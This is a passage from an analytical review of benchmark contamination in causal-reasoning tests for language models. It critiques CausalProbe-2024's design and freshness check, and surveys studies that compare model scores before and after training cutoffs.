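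Chi and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Language models predict each word from the words before it, but the order of words in a sentence often differs from the order of causes. In their example, Jack learned a programming language at home because he couldn't go to school, which was closed because of the rain. The sentence mentions the rain last, although it happened first. They argue that a model trained on word order will struggle to extract the causal order. This argument is weak as it stands. A model answering a question about Jack has the whole sentence available, and the word "because" marks the causal direction each time. They also accept that a model that has seen many phrasings of a relation may still infer it correctly, so the case for their claim depends on the test scores.

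The scores would be hard to interpret even if the tests differed only in freshness, because level 1 includes retrieval from the context and CausalProbe-2024 supplies a context with every question. If the context contains the answer, a wrong answer is a level-1 failure. The context of the Peterborough question doesn't contain the answer, since it doesn't mention efficiency, but anyone who knows what people use ChatGPT for can pick the option marked correct, and using that knowledge is also level-1 reasoning. Other questions may need real deduction, but the test doesn't identify which ones, so a low score does not show that level 2 in particular is missing.

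The models scored between 57% and 76% on questions about events they could not have read about, which is two to three times the chance level. Anyone who claims that the models only retrieve needs to explain where those correct answers came from. General knowledge and the supplied contexts may well be enough to produce them, but in that case the test has not isolated deduction.

Asking the models to think step by step changed their scores on Easy and Hard by at most two percentage points, sometimes downwards. It might have helped if the news questions called for slow deduction, but the limit of 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, left the models little room for that. Chi and colleagues also tried their own method, G²-Reasoner, which looks up general facts in a small database and tells the model to concentrate on finding the causal relationship. The largest gain on either version was 2.6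 points, for LLaMA 2 on Easy. Claude 3 Opus gained nothing on Easy and 0.4 points on Hard.

### Newer tests do not always bring lower scores

The results table in Chi and colleagues' paper contradicts their claim that performance "decreases monotonically" as the texts behind the tests become newer. Three of the four models scored seven or eight points higher on CausalNet, which dates from 2024, than on e-CARE, which dates from 2022. The fourth, LLaMA 2, scored only about one point lower on CausalNet.

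CausalNet's questions are new, but they may cover familiar material. ChatGPT generated the scenarios from what it had learned, and Chi and colleagues suspect that they resemble its training data. CausalNet therefore does not refute the idea that models rely on familiar material, and a release date after the training cutoff is weak evidence that a test's content is unfamiliar.

Models may also score high on CausalNet by using clues in the wording of the options. In the sample question, teenage tobacco use fell after a new policy, more health education online and a celebrity's remarks against smoking. The options are that the policy had minimal impact compared with other factors, that the celebrity's influence was larger than expected, and that online education was the sole reason. The passage doesn't give enough information to choose among them. The correct option, according to the answer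 key, is the celebrity's influence, and a reader used to multiple-choice tests might reach the same answer by distrusting words like "sole".

The two oldest tests, COPA and e-CARE, are an equal problem for the argument. Both have two options per question and rest on texts that all four models could have seen. Yet LLaMA 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus scored 13 to 16 points lower on e-CARE than on COPA, a larger drop than the 6 to 10 points between e-CARE and Easy. COPA's creators chose questions on which people strongly agreed, so it may simply be easier.

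Of the four models, only GPT-3.5 Turbo had pre-training data that ended before e-CARE came out in May 2022. If seeing the e-CARE questions had helped the other models much, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score should have dropped more than theirs between COPA and e-CARE. It dropped by 13.4 points, compared with 13.0 for Claude 3 Opus and 15.9 for LLaMA 3. This comparison is rough because the models also differ in ability, but it shows no sign of a large benefit from leaked e-CARE questions.

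### Correcting for guessing

A model that knows nothing gets half the e-CARE questions right and a quarter of the CausalProbe questions. Part of the fall between the two tests therefore comes from the number of options. Suppose a model has the answer to a share c of the questions and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. Its score s is then

s = c + (1 − c)/k,

and solving for c gives

c = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

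For LLaMA 2 this works out as follows:

- e-CARE: (0.684 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.37
- Easy: (0.616 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.49

Its raw score fell by about 7 points from e-CARE to Easy, but its corrected score rose by 12. The same correction for all the models gives these figures:

| Test | LLaMA 2 | LLaMA 3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| e-CARE | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
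| CausalNet | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| CausalProbe Easy | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| CausalProbe Hard | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Both LLaMA models now do better on Easy than on e-CARE, GPT-3.5 Turbo does about the same on both, and only Claude 3 Opus still does worse on Easy. But every model except LLaMA 2 still does far worse on Easy than on COPA or CausalNet, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus still do worse on Hard than on e-CARE.

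The correction assumes that a model that can't identify the answer is equally likely to pick any option, which is often false. If models can usually rule out one absurd option on Easy and guess among the other three, GPT-3.5 Turbo would also show a small fall from e-CARE, from 0.63 to 0.60, while the LLaMA models would still improve. If they can usually rule out two, all four models would fall. The comparison with e-CARE, the larger of the two older tests, therefore depends on how easily the models can rule out wrong options, which nobody measured, so the corrected table does not prove that they did equally well on old and new texts.

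Guessing also affects the Multiple-choice version. All four models did poorly when they had to choose exactly the correct options. Under a more lenient rule, which let a model miss correct options but not choose wrong ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 75% and Claude 3 Opus about 85%. Chi and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that the models rarely endorse false causal claims. But most of these questions have two or three correct options out of four. Choosing one option at random would satisfy the lenient rule on 50% of the questions with two correct options and 75% of those with three. Cautious answering may therefore explain much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's score.

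### Wrong options, answer keys and the model that wrote them

The best evidence that question writing affects scores comes from comparing the Easy and Hard versions of CausalProbe-2024. Both versions use the same articles and give four options per question, but all four models scored 5 to 7 points lower on Hard. Since the source texts are equally fresh, the gap must come from the way GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the questions, and in particular from the false cause-effect pairs it invented for the Hard version. The gap is nearly as large as the raw drop of 6 to 10 points from e-CARE to Easy.

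The supplied contexts make the news questions even harder to compare with older tests. COPA and e-CARE give a one-sentence premise, and the reader fills in the rest from common knowledge, while the news questions come with a short account of the event. Chi and colleagues defend this as more realistic and report that the contexts improved the models' scores considerably. Some errors without a context were therefore due to missing facts about the event rather than bad reasoning. Such errors could remain, since the contexts presumably leave out other facts from the articles.

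Some of the keyed answers are debatable. In the Peterborough question, the context mentions the council's AI strategy and guidelines, though only as things under consideration, but does not mention efficiency. Another question is about what the surge of interest in AI led to in media coverage. According to the context, it led to more coverage, but that is not one of the options. The keyed answer is a greater responsibility on the media to report accurately. An abridged copy of the same question elsewhere in the paper marks option 2 instead of option 3, perhaps because of a mistake in preparing the illustration.

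To see whether bad questions had caused the low scores, Chi and colleagues scored the models again on the 232 questions that passed the volunteer check. Claude 3 Opus rose from 69.2% to 73.3% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 67.1% to 69.8%. LLaMA 3 gained less than a point, and LLaMA 2 lost nearly two. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so these changes may be due to chance. The result makes it unlikely that faulty answer keys explain most of the errors on Hard, but the rescoring didn't test whether the number of options or the quality of the wrong ones affected the scores.

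GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the Easy questions and their answer key from the full article, but when it later took the test, its answers differed from its own key on 27% of the questions. The two-sentence context that replaced the article may have left out information it needed, or the key may have been somewhat arbitrary to begin with. Either way, some answers are marked wrong for reasons that have little to do with a model's ability to reason about causes. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of question writer may have introduced bias, including a tendency to produce certain kinds of questions and answers, and suggest using several models and human writers in future.

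The volunteers' answers are the strongest support for the original interpretation, although Chi and colleagues do not use them this way. Before any were screened out, the 17 volunteers averaged 87% on the 20 Hard questions. People had scored 92% on a sample of e-CARE. After correction for guessing, people did about equally well on both tests, with 0.83 on Hard and 0.84 on e-CARE, while Claude 3 Opus fell from 0.72 on e-CARE to 0.59 on Hard. If this held up, it would suggest that Hard is not simply a harder test, at least for people. But 20 questions are very few, different people took the two tests, and no one has reported how the models did on those 20 questions.

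A better comparison would change only the articles' dates. The same procedure could turn BBC and *Guardian* articles from, say, early 2021 into questions with the same format and writer. All four models could have trained on those articles, so a drop in scores from the 2021 questions to the 2024 questions would be much better evidence about the effect of freshness. However, having a language model write the questions can hide such a drop.

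### Why the freshness check fails

Chi and colleagues wanted evidence besides dates that the news texts were new to the models, so they ran Min-K% Prob, a membership inference method that averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens. They could run it only on LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3, because the GPT and Claude services did not return the probabilities of input text. They reported the average as a negative log-likelihood, which is the log-probability with its minus sign removed, so a smaller number means the text was more predictable to the model. The table shows their results for the least likely 20% of tokens.

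| Test | Written by | LLaMA 2 | LLaMA 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | People | 10.57 | 12.21 |
| e-CARE | People | 11.20 | 12.98 |
| CausalNet | ChatGPT | 8.84 | 9.45 |
| CausalProbe Easy | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.27 | 7.29 |
| CausalProbe Hard | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.86 | 7.77 |

In natural logarithms, LLaMA 3's value of 7.29 for Easy corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 1,500 for each of the hardest tokens, and its 12.21 for COPA corresponds to about 1 in 200,000.

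Chi and colleagues treat the smaller value as a sign that a text is fresh. Shi and colleagues, who proposed the method, use the opposite rule. If a model assigns fairly high probability to even the hardest-to-predict words of a text, the text was probably in its training data. The two rules diverge in the appendix to the CausalProbe paper, which correctly repeats the assumption that unseen texts contain more improbable words, but then states that a text scoring above the threshold was not in the training data.

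Correcting the direction of the rule does not fix the check. The news questions would then rank as the most familiar of the five sets and e-CARE as the least, although the news articles did not exist when the models' pre-training data ended. The method must be measuring something other than exposure during training. One possible explanation is length. A COPA question has about 25 words, so its least likely 20% is only a few tokens, and the model has little preceding text to help predict them. A CausalProbe question is longer and repeats itself. For example, "Peterborough mayor Nick Sandford" is hard to predict in the context but easy to predict when it recurs in the question. Such repetition lowers the average even if the model never saw the text in training.

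Writing style can also affect these values. For both LLaMA models, the values were highest on the two tests that people wrote and lowest on the three that a language model wrote. Machine-written text tends to consist of words to which language models assign high probability, so it should be predictable to other models too, whatever its date.

The age difference that undermined WikiMIA should have made the 2024 news look less predictable than the old tests. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that later texts share fewer word sequences with a model's training data, and *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that Min-K% Prob could distinguish older Wikipedia articles from ones written after 2023 even when neither were in the model's training data. Instead, the news looked more predictable, so length and style probably outweighed any effect of date.

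A safer check would compare texts of the same length and style, some known to be in the training data and others known not to be. Shi and colleagues came closer to this when they looked for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. They first set a threshold using excerpts of equal length from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 books published in 2023, although the two sets still differed in age.

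The source dates are still good evidence that the articles were not in the four models' pre-training data. Chi and colleagues claim only that the articles could not have been there word for word. They say they cannot fully confirm that the content is new to the models, because pre-training data that does not cover a recent event may still cover a similar one.

The test's sample questions support this caution. Interest in AI had surged, and journalists had argued over how to cover it, well before Claude 3 Opus's cutoff in August 2023, so a 2024 article can describe a process that other writers had been discussing for a year. Such familiar content would make the news questions easier, so it cannot explain the models' lower scores on them.

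### Which models have outgrown the test

CausalProbe-2024 was a post-cutoff test for the four models in the original experiment, but it is not one for most current models. Chi and colleagues presented the paper on 12 December 2024, and it gives a public GitHub address for the questions. They posted it on a preprint server on 26 June 2025, which will have spread it further. With December 2024 as the approximate release date, the three dates give the following result:

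| Training cutoff | Could it have read the articles? | Could it have read the released questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2024 | No | No |
| January to April 2024 | Some of them | No |
| May to November 2024 | Yes | Probably not |
| December 2024 or later | Yes | Yes |

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are both in the last row, so a high score from either would not show whether the model worked out the answers or recalled them from its training data.

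Published scores for newer models are scarce. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) report in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, answered 80.3% of the Easy questions correctly. They compare this with 75.0% for "Claude 3.5 Opus", apparently meaning Claude 3 Opus, the model Chi and colleagues tested. The DeepSeek model came out in January 2025, nine months after the last of the articles and about a month after the conference. It could easily have been trained on the articles, and less easily on the questions. Its lead of about five points over a much larger model may therefore come from better reasoning or from training on the articles.

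Chen and colleagues then trained the model further on thousands of generated problems that require calculations from a stated causal model. Its accuracy rose from 27.2% to 93.5% on CaLM, which has problems of the same type, and from 57.7% to 71.9% on CLadder, another test generated from causal models. On CausalProbe Easy, whose questions are about the news, accuracy barely changed, from 80.3% to 80.5%, a difference of about seven questions. The Easy questions therefore have little to do with the ability to calculate interventions and counterfactuals, and their freshness is not the reason.

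## Comparing scores on questions from before and after the cutoff

Some sources publish new questions in the same format every year. When a model's training cutoff falls partway through such a series, researchers can test the model on the whole series and check whether its score drops at the cutoff. They call such a drop post-cutoff decay. The comparison is a natural experiment because the developer chose when to stop collecting data for reasons unrelated to the test, and that choice divided the questions into ones the model could have seen and ones it could not.

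Questions from a single series differ much less than the separate tests that Chi and colleagues compared. Training a model on a random half of the questions and comparing its scores on the two halves isolates the effect of contamination even better, but researchers can only do this with models they can train themselves. Comparing questions from before and after the cutoff also works on commercial models whose training data is secret.

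### What the comparison assumes

A drop at the cutoff can have two sources:

fall in score = gain from having seen the older questions + increase in difficulty

Suppose a model scores 70% on the older questions and 62% on the newer ones. If both sets are equally hard, exposure raised the older score by 8 points. If the newer questions are 8 points harder, exposure had no effect, and if they are 3 points easier, it raised the score by 11 points.

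A second model with a later cutoff helps to separate the effect of exposure from a change in question difficulty. If model X's training data ends in June 2024 and model Y's in December 2024, the questions from July to December are new to X but not to Y. If those questions are harder than earlier ones, both models' scores should drop in July. If X's scores drop in July and Y's drop in January, exposure is the more likely cause.

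The stated cutoff also has to be accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-4's training included a small amount of later data, and the two studies of GPT-4 below give different cutoffs, September 2021 and January 2022. If the model saw some of the supposedly unseen questions, its score drops less after the cutoff, so a wrong cutoff tends to hide contamination rather than create a false sign of it. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how models handle conflicts between their own knowledge and a supplied passage, guards against this by leaving a six-month gap between its 1,827 questions about events up to April 2024 and its 1,802 about events from November 2024 onwards. It also tests each model on every question without the passage, to find out what the model knows instead of inferring this from dates.

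### Programming problems and their popularity

In March 2023 Horace He posted that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and none of ten recent ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale, with 6,738 Codeforces problems from before September 2021, which it gives as the cutoff of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 1,378 from after it. The models wrote a program for each problem, and the pass rate was the share of test inputs for which the program gave the right output.

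They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, as a rough measure of how many copies a model might have seen. They then used a regression to estimate how the odds of passing (passes divided by failures) changed with the logarithm of this count, holding constant each problem's Codeforces difficulty rating. The table shows the change in the odds for each one-unit increase in the logarithm, with 95% confidence intervals.

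| Model | Problems before the cutoff | Problems after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +4.5% (3.9 to 5.1) | 0.0% (−1.4 to 1.4) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.5% (1.9 to 3.1) | +1.4% (−0.2 to 3.0) |

The effect is modest. If the logarithm is natural, a problem with a thousand times as many mentions as another has a log count about 6.9 higher. For GPT-4, this multiplies the odds of passing by 1.045 to the power 6.9, or about 1.36, which would raise a pass rate of 50% to about 58%.

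This link between GitHub mentions and the pass rate is better evidence of contamination than a fall in the pass rate alone. Newer problems might be harder, which would lower the pass rate after the cutoff even if the model had never seen any of the problems, but it wouldn't explain why popularity stops mattering. Popular problems might also be easier in some way that the difficulty ratings miss, but then the link should continue after the cutoff, and for GPT-4 it disappears. The team counted mentions in July 2023, when newer problems had had less time to accumulate them. This makes a link harder to detect, but the estimate for GPT-4 is precise enough to exclude an effect of 4.5%.

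The evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo is contaminated is weaker, because its two intervals overlap. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this model may have seen more text from after its cutoff. Their slides for a later version, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024), set three conditions for concluding that a model is contaminated: a positive link before the cutoff, no link after it, and a statistically significant difference between the two. The slides conclude that only GPT-4 is likely contaminated.

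Some of the study's results are harder to explain. When Roberts and colleagues gave the models a problem's number and asked for its title, the problem's popularity on GitHub made no difference to the answers. When they asked for the problem's descriptive tags, the models did worse on more popular problems, perhaps because people who copy a problem rarely copy its tags. The problems also changed over time. The typical test input shown in the problem statement was 18 characters long before the cutoff and 38 after it. According to the slides, such shifts are certain in any natural dataset collected over time, and all their effects are hard to disentangle.

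The second source was Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing code. The models had to give the final number directly. Across the 765 puzzles from before the cutoff, GPT-4's odds of success rose by 48% per unit of GitHub presence. Neither model solved any of the 72 puzzles from after the cutoff. Without any successes, the regression cannot estimate a link between GitHub presence and success, so the finding of "no link" after the cutoff is not evidence that none exists. Roberts and colleagues argue that solving any Project Euler puzzle without running code points to memorisation. That is persuasive for the harder puzzles, but the first one on the site only asks for the sum of the multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000, which a model could work out.

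### When a language model writes the questions

People wrote the problems on both websites, and the models answered them in their original wording. In many newer tests, a language model instead writes the questions from texts with known dates. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) examined whether scores on such tests still fall after the cutoff.

The starting pool was 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini used theorems in these papers to write questions, each with a single definite answer that takes more than five steps to reach. GPT-4.1 filtered out trivial and duplicate questions, and a manual check removed 47 of the remaining 1,690, leaving 1,643 spread roughly evenly over the 26 months. Eight models from four developers then answered these questions. The models' cutoffs fell between October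 2023 and January 2025.

On average, the models scored 2.19 points higher on questions from after their cutoffs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 3.78. Scores rose in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject, and fell only for Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini in mathematics.

The interval is probably too narrow because the calculation treats the 16 changes as independent. The models in each subject answered the same questions, so a drift in difficulty would move their scores together. All eight models improved in physics, by 3.6 points on average, compared with 0.8 in mathematics, which suggests such a drift. Zhang and colleagues call the rise a puzzle and suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial ones, which would produce easier questions. If so, this could hide a gain of several points from exposure.

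To find out whether the source papers or the way the questions were written explained why scores did not fall after the cutoff, the researchers made a second set of questions from the same papers by blanking out five meaningful terms in each abstract. A separate copy of o4-mini judged whether each blank was filled in correctly. The table shows the change in score after the cutoff, in percentage points, for the three models tested on both sets.

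| Model | Machine-written, mathematics | Machine-written, physics | Blanks in abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +1.6 | +3.7 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.5 | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +4.1 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

Three other models' scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points on fill-in-the-blank questions from RealMath, an earlier collection based on mathematics papers. All six models' scores fell, but the drops are small. The results in the table are based on about 2,000 blanks from 400 papers. If roughly half of those blanks came from after a model's cutoff, the margin of error on each change is at least four points, so any one of the three drops in the table could be due to chance.

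Filling in a blank is also an imperfect test of memory. One of the sample abstracts introduces a "[blank] Schur process" and then names "the symplectic Schur process" two sentences later, so a reader can fill the blank without having seen the paper. A model may also do worse on newer abstracts because the field has adopted new terms since the model's cutoff, even if the model never memorised any older abstract. Das and colleagues found such a change in vocabulary between research papers from two consecutive months.

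Zhang and colleagues then had o4-mini reword existing questions. For LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, they used 400 problems and kept the solution method the same. The changes were slight. For example, a problem about matching round brackets became one about square brackets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed clear post-cutoff decay on the original problems but not on the reworded ones. This supports the view that the original decay came from memory. If the newer problems had been harder, they should have stayed harder after rewording, since they still needed the same algorithms.

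The third set consisted of multiple-choice questions about dated news events from Wikipedia. Here o4-mini reworded the question and left the options alone.

| Model | Change after the cutoff, original wording | Change after the cutoff, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 | −1.0 | +2.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.6 | −5.0 |

With reworded questions, about two thirds of GPT-4o mini's drop in score after the cutoff remained. This is expected for questions about news, because a model that has never read about an event lacks the relevant fact however the question is worded. The drop that remains may therefore reflect differences in knowledge of the events, while familiarity with the original text may explain the other third.

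### Tracing an answer to a training document

Zhang and colleagues suspected that machine writing changes the source material so much that models no longer recall it. To look for evidence inside a model, they used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training document had counted slightly more during training. The method avoids training the model again. For one question and one document, it works as follows:

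1. Work out how a small change in each of the model's weights (its internal numbers) would affect the log-probability of the answer.
2. Work out how extra training on the document would change each weight.
3. Multiply the two figures for each weight and add up the results.

In symbols, the influence of document z is approximately

−∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here f is the log-probability of the answer given the question, and L(z) is the model's prediction error on the document z. The gradient ∇ lists how much a quantity changes when each weight changes slightly. G is a matrix that describes how sharply the error curves as the weights change, which determines how far extra training would move them. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

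Suppose a model has two weights. Extra training on a research paper would change them by 3 and 0, and extra training on a textbook would change them by 1 and 1. For a fill-in-the-blank question from the paper's abstract, the effects of the two weights on the answer are 2 and 1. The paper's influence is then 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6 and the textbook's is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so the paper ranks first. For a multi-step question that also comes from the paper, the effects might be 0.5 and 2. The paper's influence is then 1.5 and the textbook's is 2.5, so the textbook ranks first.

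The experiment used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, whose training data is public. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 papers known to be in that data and wrote one question of each kind from every paper. They then ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their influence on each answer.

| Rank of the source paper | Blanks | Machine-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.5% (31 of 40) | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
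| In the top three | 100% (40 of 40) | 25% (10 of 40) |

The gap between the two kinds of question is too large to be due to chance, even with 40 papers. But the first column partly reflects how the blanks were made. A fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract, so the document with the same words has an advantage whether or not the model would have filled the blank correctly. In the second column, the source paper ranks first for 7 of the 40 machine-written questions. A document picked at random would rank first once in 10,000 times, so some of these questions are still strongly connected to their source papers.

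Zhang and colleagues say that contamination can be present even when scores don't fall after the cutoff, since the 40 papers were in the training data and most of the machine-written questions showed little sign of it. *ResearchBench* (2025), a test of scientific discovery built from 2024 papers, relies on the inference they warn against. Models scored about the same on papers from after July 2024 as on the full set, and *ResearchBench* took this as proof that its method "effectively avoids data contamination". Because the full set includes the later papers, this comparison understates any difference between earlier and later papers.

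A steady score across the cutoff may be fair even though the source texts were in the training data. It suggests that exposure to those texts did not help the model much, but only if the newer questions are as hard as the older ones. Even then, it does not rule out gains that spread to unseen questions, as in the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues on MuSR.

### What this means for machine-written causal tests

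Many causal tests, including CausalProbe-2024, are machine-written from text with known dates. *Test of Time* implies that equal scores on its questions and on matching questions from 2021 news would be weak evidence that the models had not read the 2021 articles.

It is less clear that machine writing would remove the fall in scores on a causal test. A mathematics question that takes more than five steps requires reasoning that the paper's abstract doesn't spell out, but a news article often states the answer to a causal question outright. In the earlier example of the bakery that closed because of bridge repairs, a model trained on the article can give the cause even if "Why did the bakery close?" is reworded. The Wikipedia questions are therefore probably a better guide to causal news tests than the mathematics questions, and rewording the Wikipedia questions only reduced the largest fall.

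A test designer could learn more by writing two kinds of question from every article. One would blank out a phrase in an original sentence, and the other would ask for a consequence that the article does not mention, such as what would have happened to a bakery if its repairs had finished a month earlier. If scores were lower for articles published after the cutoff, but only on the fill-in-the-blank questions, that would suggest that the model had seen the older articles but gained little from them on the causal questions.

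### Causal tests that make the comparison

Romanou, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *CRAB*, split a causal test by date. They took 173 news articles on 20 major stories from the previous ten years, used GPT-3 to extract the main events, and paid people to rate 2,730 pairs of events from 0 to 100 for how much one event caused the other. The models were given the articles, cut to 250 words each, and performed four tasks. The table gives scores for events before and after January 2022, which the paper treats as the official cutoff of GPT-3 and GPT-4. The scores are F1 averages over the possible answers, out of 100.

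| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3 | Flan-Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the main cause from four events | 63.3 → 44.5 | 64.5 → 54.5 | 44.1 → 35.4 |
| Rate the causal link from 0 to 100 | 56.4 → 53.5 | 26.6 → 25.2 | 22.0 → 21.3 |
| Say whether one event caused the other | 76.5 → 72.0 | 56.9 → 57.5 | 62.1 → 58.7 |
| Choose one of four strengths for the link | 43.1 → 46.7 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.2 → 10.7 |

Romanou and colleagues cite the falls in the first two tasks and suggest that memory of the older events may have helped the models. GPT-4's score on the first task fell by nearly 19 points, far more than any score in *Test of Time*, even though the model was given the articles. But scores on the other tasks fell slightly or not at all, and GPT-4 did better on the newer events when it had to choose one of four strengths.

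There is also good reason to suspect that the newer multiple-choice questions were harder. Flan-Alpaca, a small model with 3 billion parameters, lost almost 9 points on them, nearly as many as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Small models generally memorise less, so if memorisation were the main cause, Flan-Alpaca should have lost much less. Subtracting its drop from those of the larger models, as a rough allowance for difficulty, leaves a drop of about 1 point for GPT-3 and 10 for GPT-4.

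The mix of questions may have changed too. GPT-4 scored 67.3 when the effect and its main cause came from the same article and 43.1 when they came from different ones. This gap is wider than the one between old and new events, so the score could have fallen largely because more of the newer questions span two articles. Romanou and colleagues do not report the share of such questions for each period. The 2,730 pairs also come from only 20 stories, so a few difficult stories on one side of the cutoff could produce a large difference. The older stories include the Notre-Dame fire and the Panama Papers, while several of the newer ones concern finance, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and the takeover of Credit Suisse.

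*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) makes a smaller comparison. Its test, ReCITE, gives a model the text of a research paper without its causal diagram and asks it to reconstruct the diagram. Of the 292 papers, 35 date from 2024 or later. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.288 on papers from before its cutoff and 0.339 on later ones. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.459 and 0.476, and Qwen 2.5 32B scored 0.388 and 0.342. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Saklad and colleagues conclude that training on the papers made no difference.

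That conclusion is reasonable for Llama, because all 35 papers came out after its December 2023 cutoff. The variation in its scores from paper to paper gives a margin of error of about 0.06, so a fall of more than about 0.01 is unlikely. Qwen's cutoff was September 2024, so fewer than 35 papers were new to it, and its results are compatible with a fall of more than 0.1. Memorization also matters less when a model is given the whole paper.

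*EconCausal* (2025) has the dates needed for a larger comparison. It takes the direction of causal effects from 5,006 economics papers that first circulated as working papers between 1991 and 2025. The comparison would have to split questions by working paper date, since each result was public from then on, even if a journal published it years later.

One test based on clinical trials partly corrects for changes in difficulty. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) has models predict how much better or worse patients did on a treatment than on the comparison treatment or placebo. Each model makes every prediction twice, once with the treatment named and once with it hidden. Interventional skill is the share of the squared error that disappears when the treatment is named. If the average squared error is 0.040 with the treatment hidden and 0.036 with it named,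 the skill is 1 − 0.036/0.040 = 0.10. When newer trials are harder to predict in general, both errors rise, and much of the increase cancels out in the ratio.

For Llama 3.1 70B, skill was 0.10 on comparisons whose results it might have seen and 0.01 on 217 comparisons from trials that finished and reported after its cutoff. The confidence interval for the difference of −0.09 runs from −0.24 to 0.06, and Koyun concludes that the data can neither confirm nor exclude memorisation. When the prompt also included the labels and descriptions of the patient groups from the posted results, skill on the newer trials was 0.09, the same as on the full test, but those descriptions can contain hints about the outcome.

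Koyun could not make the comparison for newer models because the test had no suitable trials from after Claude Sonnet 5's cutoff and only five from after Claude Haiku 4.5's. Trial results take years to appear, so almost every result in the collection can predate a new model's cutoff.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tests models only on economics papers that first became public after their cutoffs. The models read each study's plan and forecast its results. This design can't measure a drop in scores after the cutoff, but accurate forecasts are still informative because the models could not have recalled the published results. On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no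 effect.

Early drafts or talks could still have leaked some results, so Vivalt checks for this by excluding the papers with the most accurate forecasts and by having models flag any result they recall. The models flagged none in the papers used, but flagged some in papers that Vivalt had already excluded because their findings were public earlier. A forecaster could also beat both benchmarks by using the typical size of effects on a given outcome, without understanding the treatment. Hiding the treatment, as Koyun does, would show how much of the accuracy comes from these typical effect sizes.

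## Experiments with models whose training data is known

A training cutoff can rule out that a model was trained on a text, but cannot confirm it. The developers of a few models, including Pythia and OLMo, have published the training data, so researchers can look up which texts a model was trained on and compare its answers about those texts with its answers about similar texts that were not in the data. Researchers can also add test questions to the data and train a model on it themselves, choosing at random which questions to add and how many times to repeat them. This takes far more computation, but the random choice makes the added and omitted questions equally hard on average.

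### Causal sentences that models had already read

Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci used the look-up method in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*. They took sentences from PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts. Other researchers had already labelled these sentences by the kind of claim they make: direct causal, conditional causal (causation with a hedge such as "may"), correlational, or no relationship. The Pile contains PubMed abstracts, so the sentences should have been in the training data of models trained on it. For comparison, they collected sentences from abstracts published after 2024, too late to be in any of the models' training data.

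Six of the seven models had trained on the Pile: three sizes of Pythia, GPT-J, and two versions of Dolly, which is Pythia with further training to follow instructions. The seventh, Qwen 7B, had not and served as a control. The models did two tasks:

- **Classification.** The model reads a sentence and chooses one of the four labels. For every Pile-trained model, accuracy on seen and unseen sentences differed by less than 1.5 percentage points.
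- **Recognition.** The model gets a question and several answers with the same meaning, one of which is the original sentence. A model that remembered the original should favour it. The Pile-trained models picked it 24.8% of the time, and guessing would give 25%.

The results can't support Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues' conclusion that the models fail because they lack a structured representation of causes, rather than because they have seen too few examples. On the classification task, the Pile-trained models scored between 17.5% and 25.1%, at or below the chance level of 25%, so any advantage from familiarity with the sentences would have been hard to detect. Qwen scored 32.8%, but a model that always answered "no relationship" would have scored about 42%.

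The multiple-choice format may have been the obstacle. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models both score 25.4% on MMLU, whose questions also have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. These models may be unable to do this sort of test.

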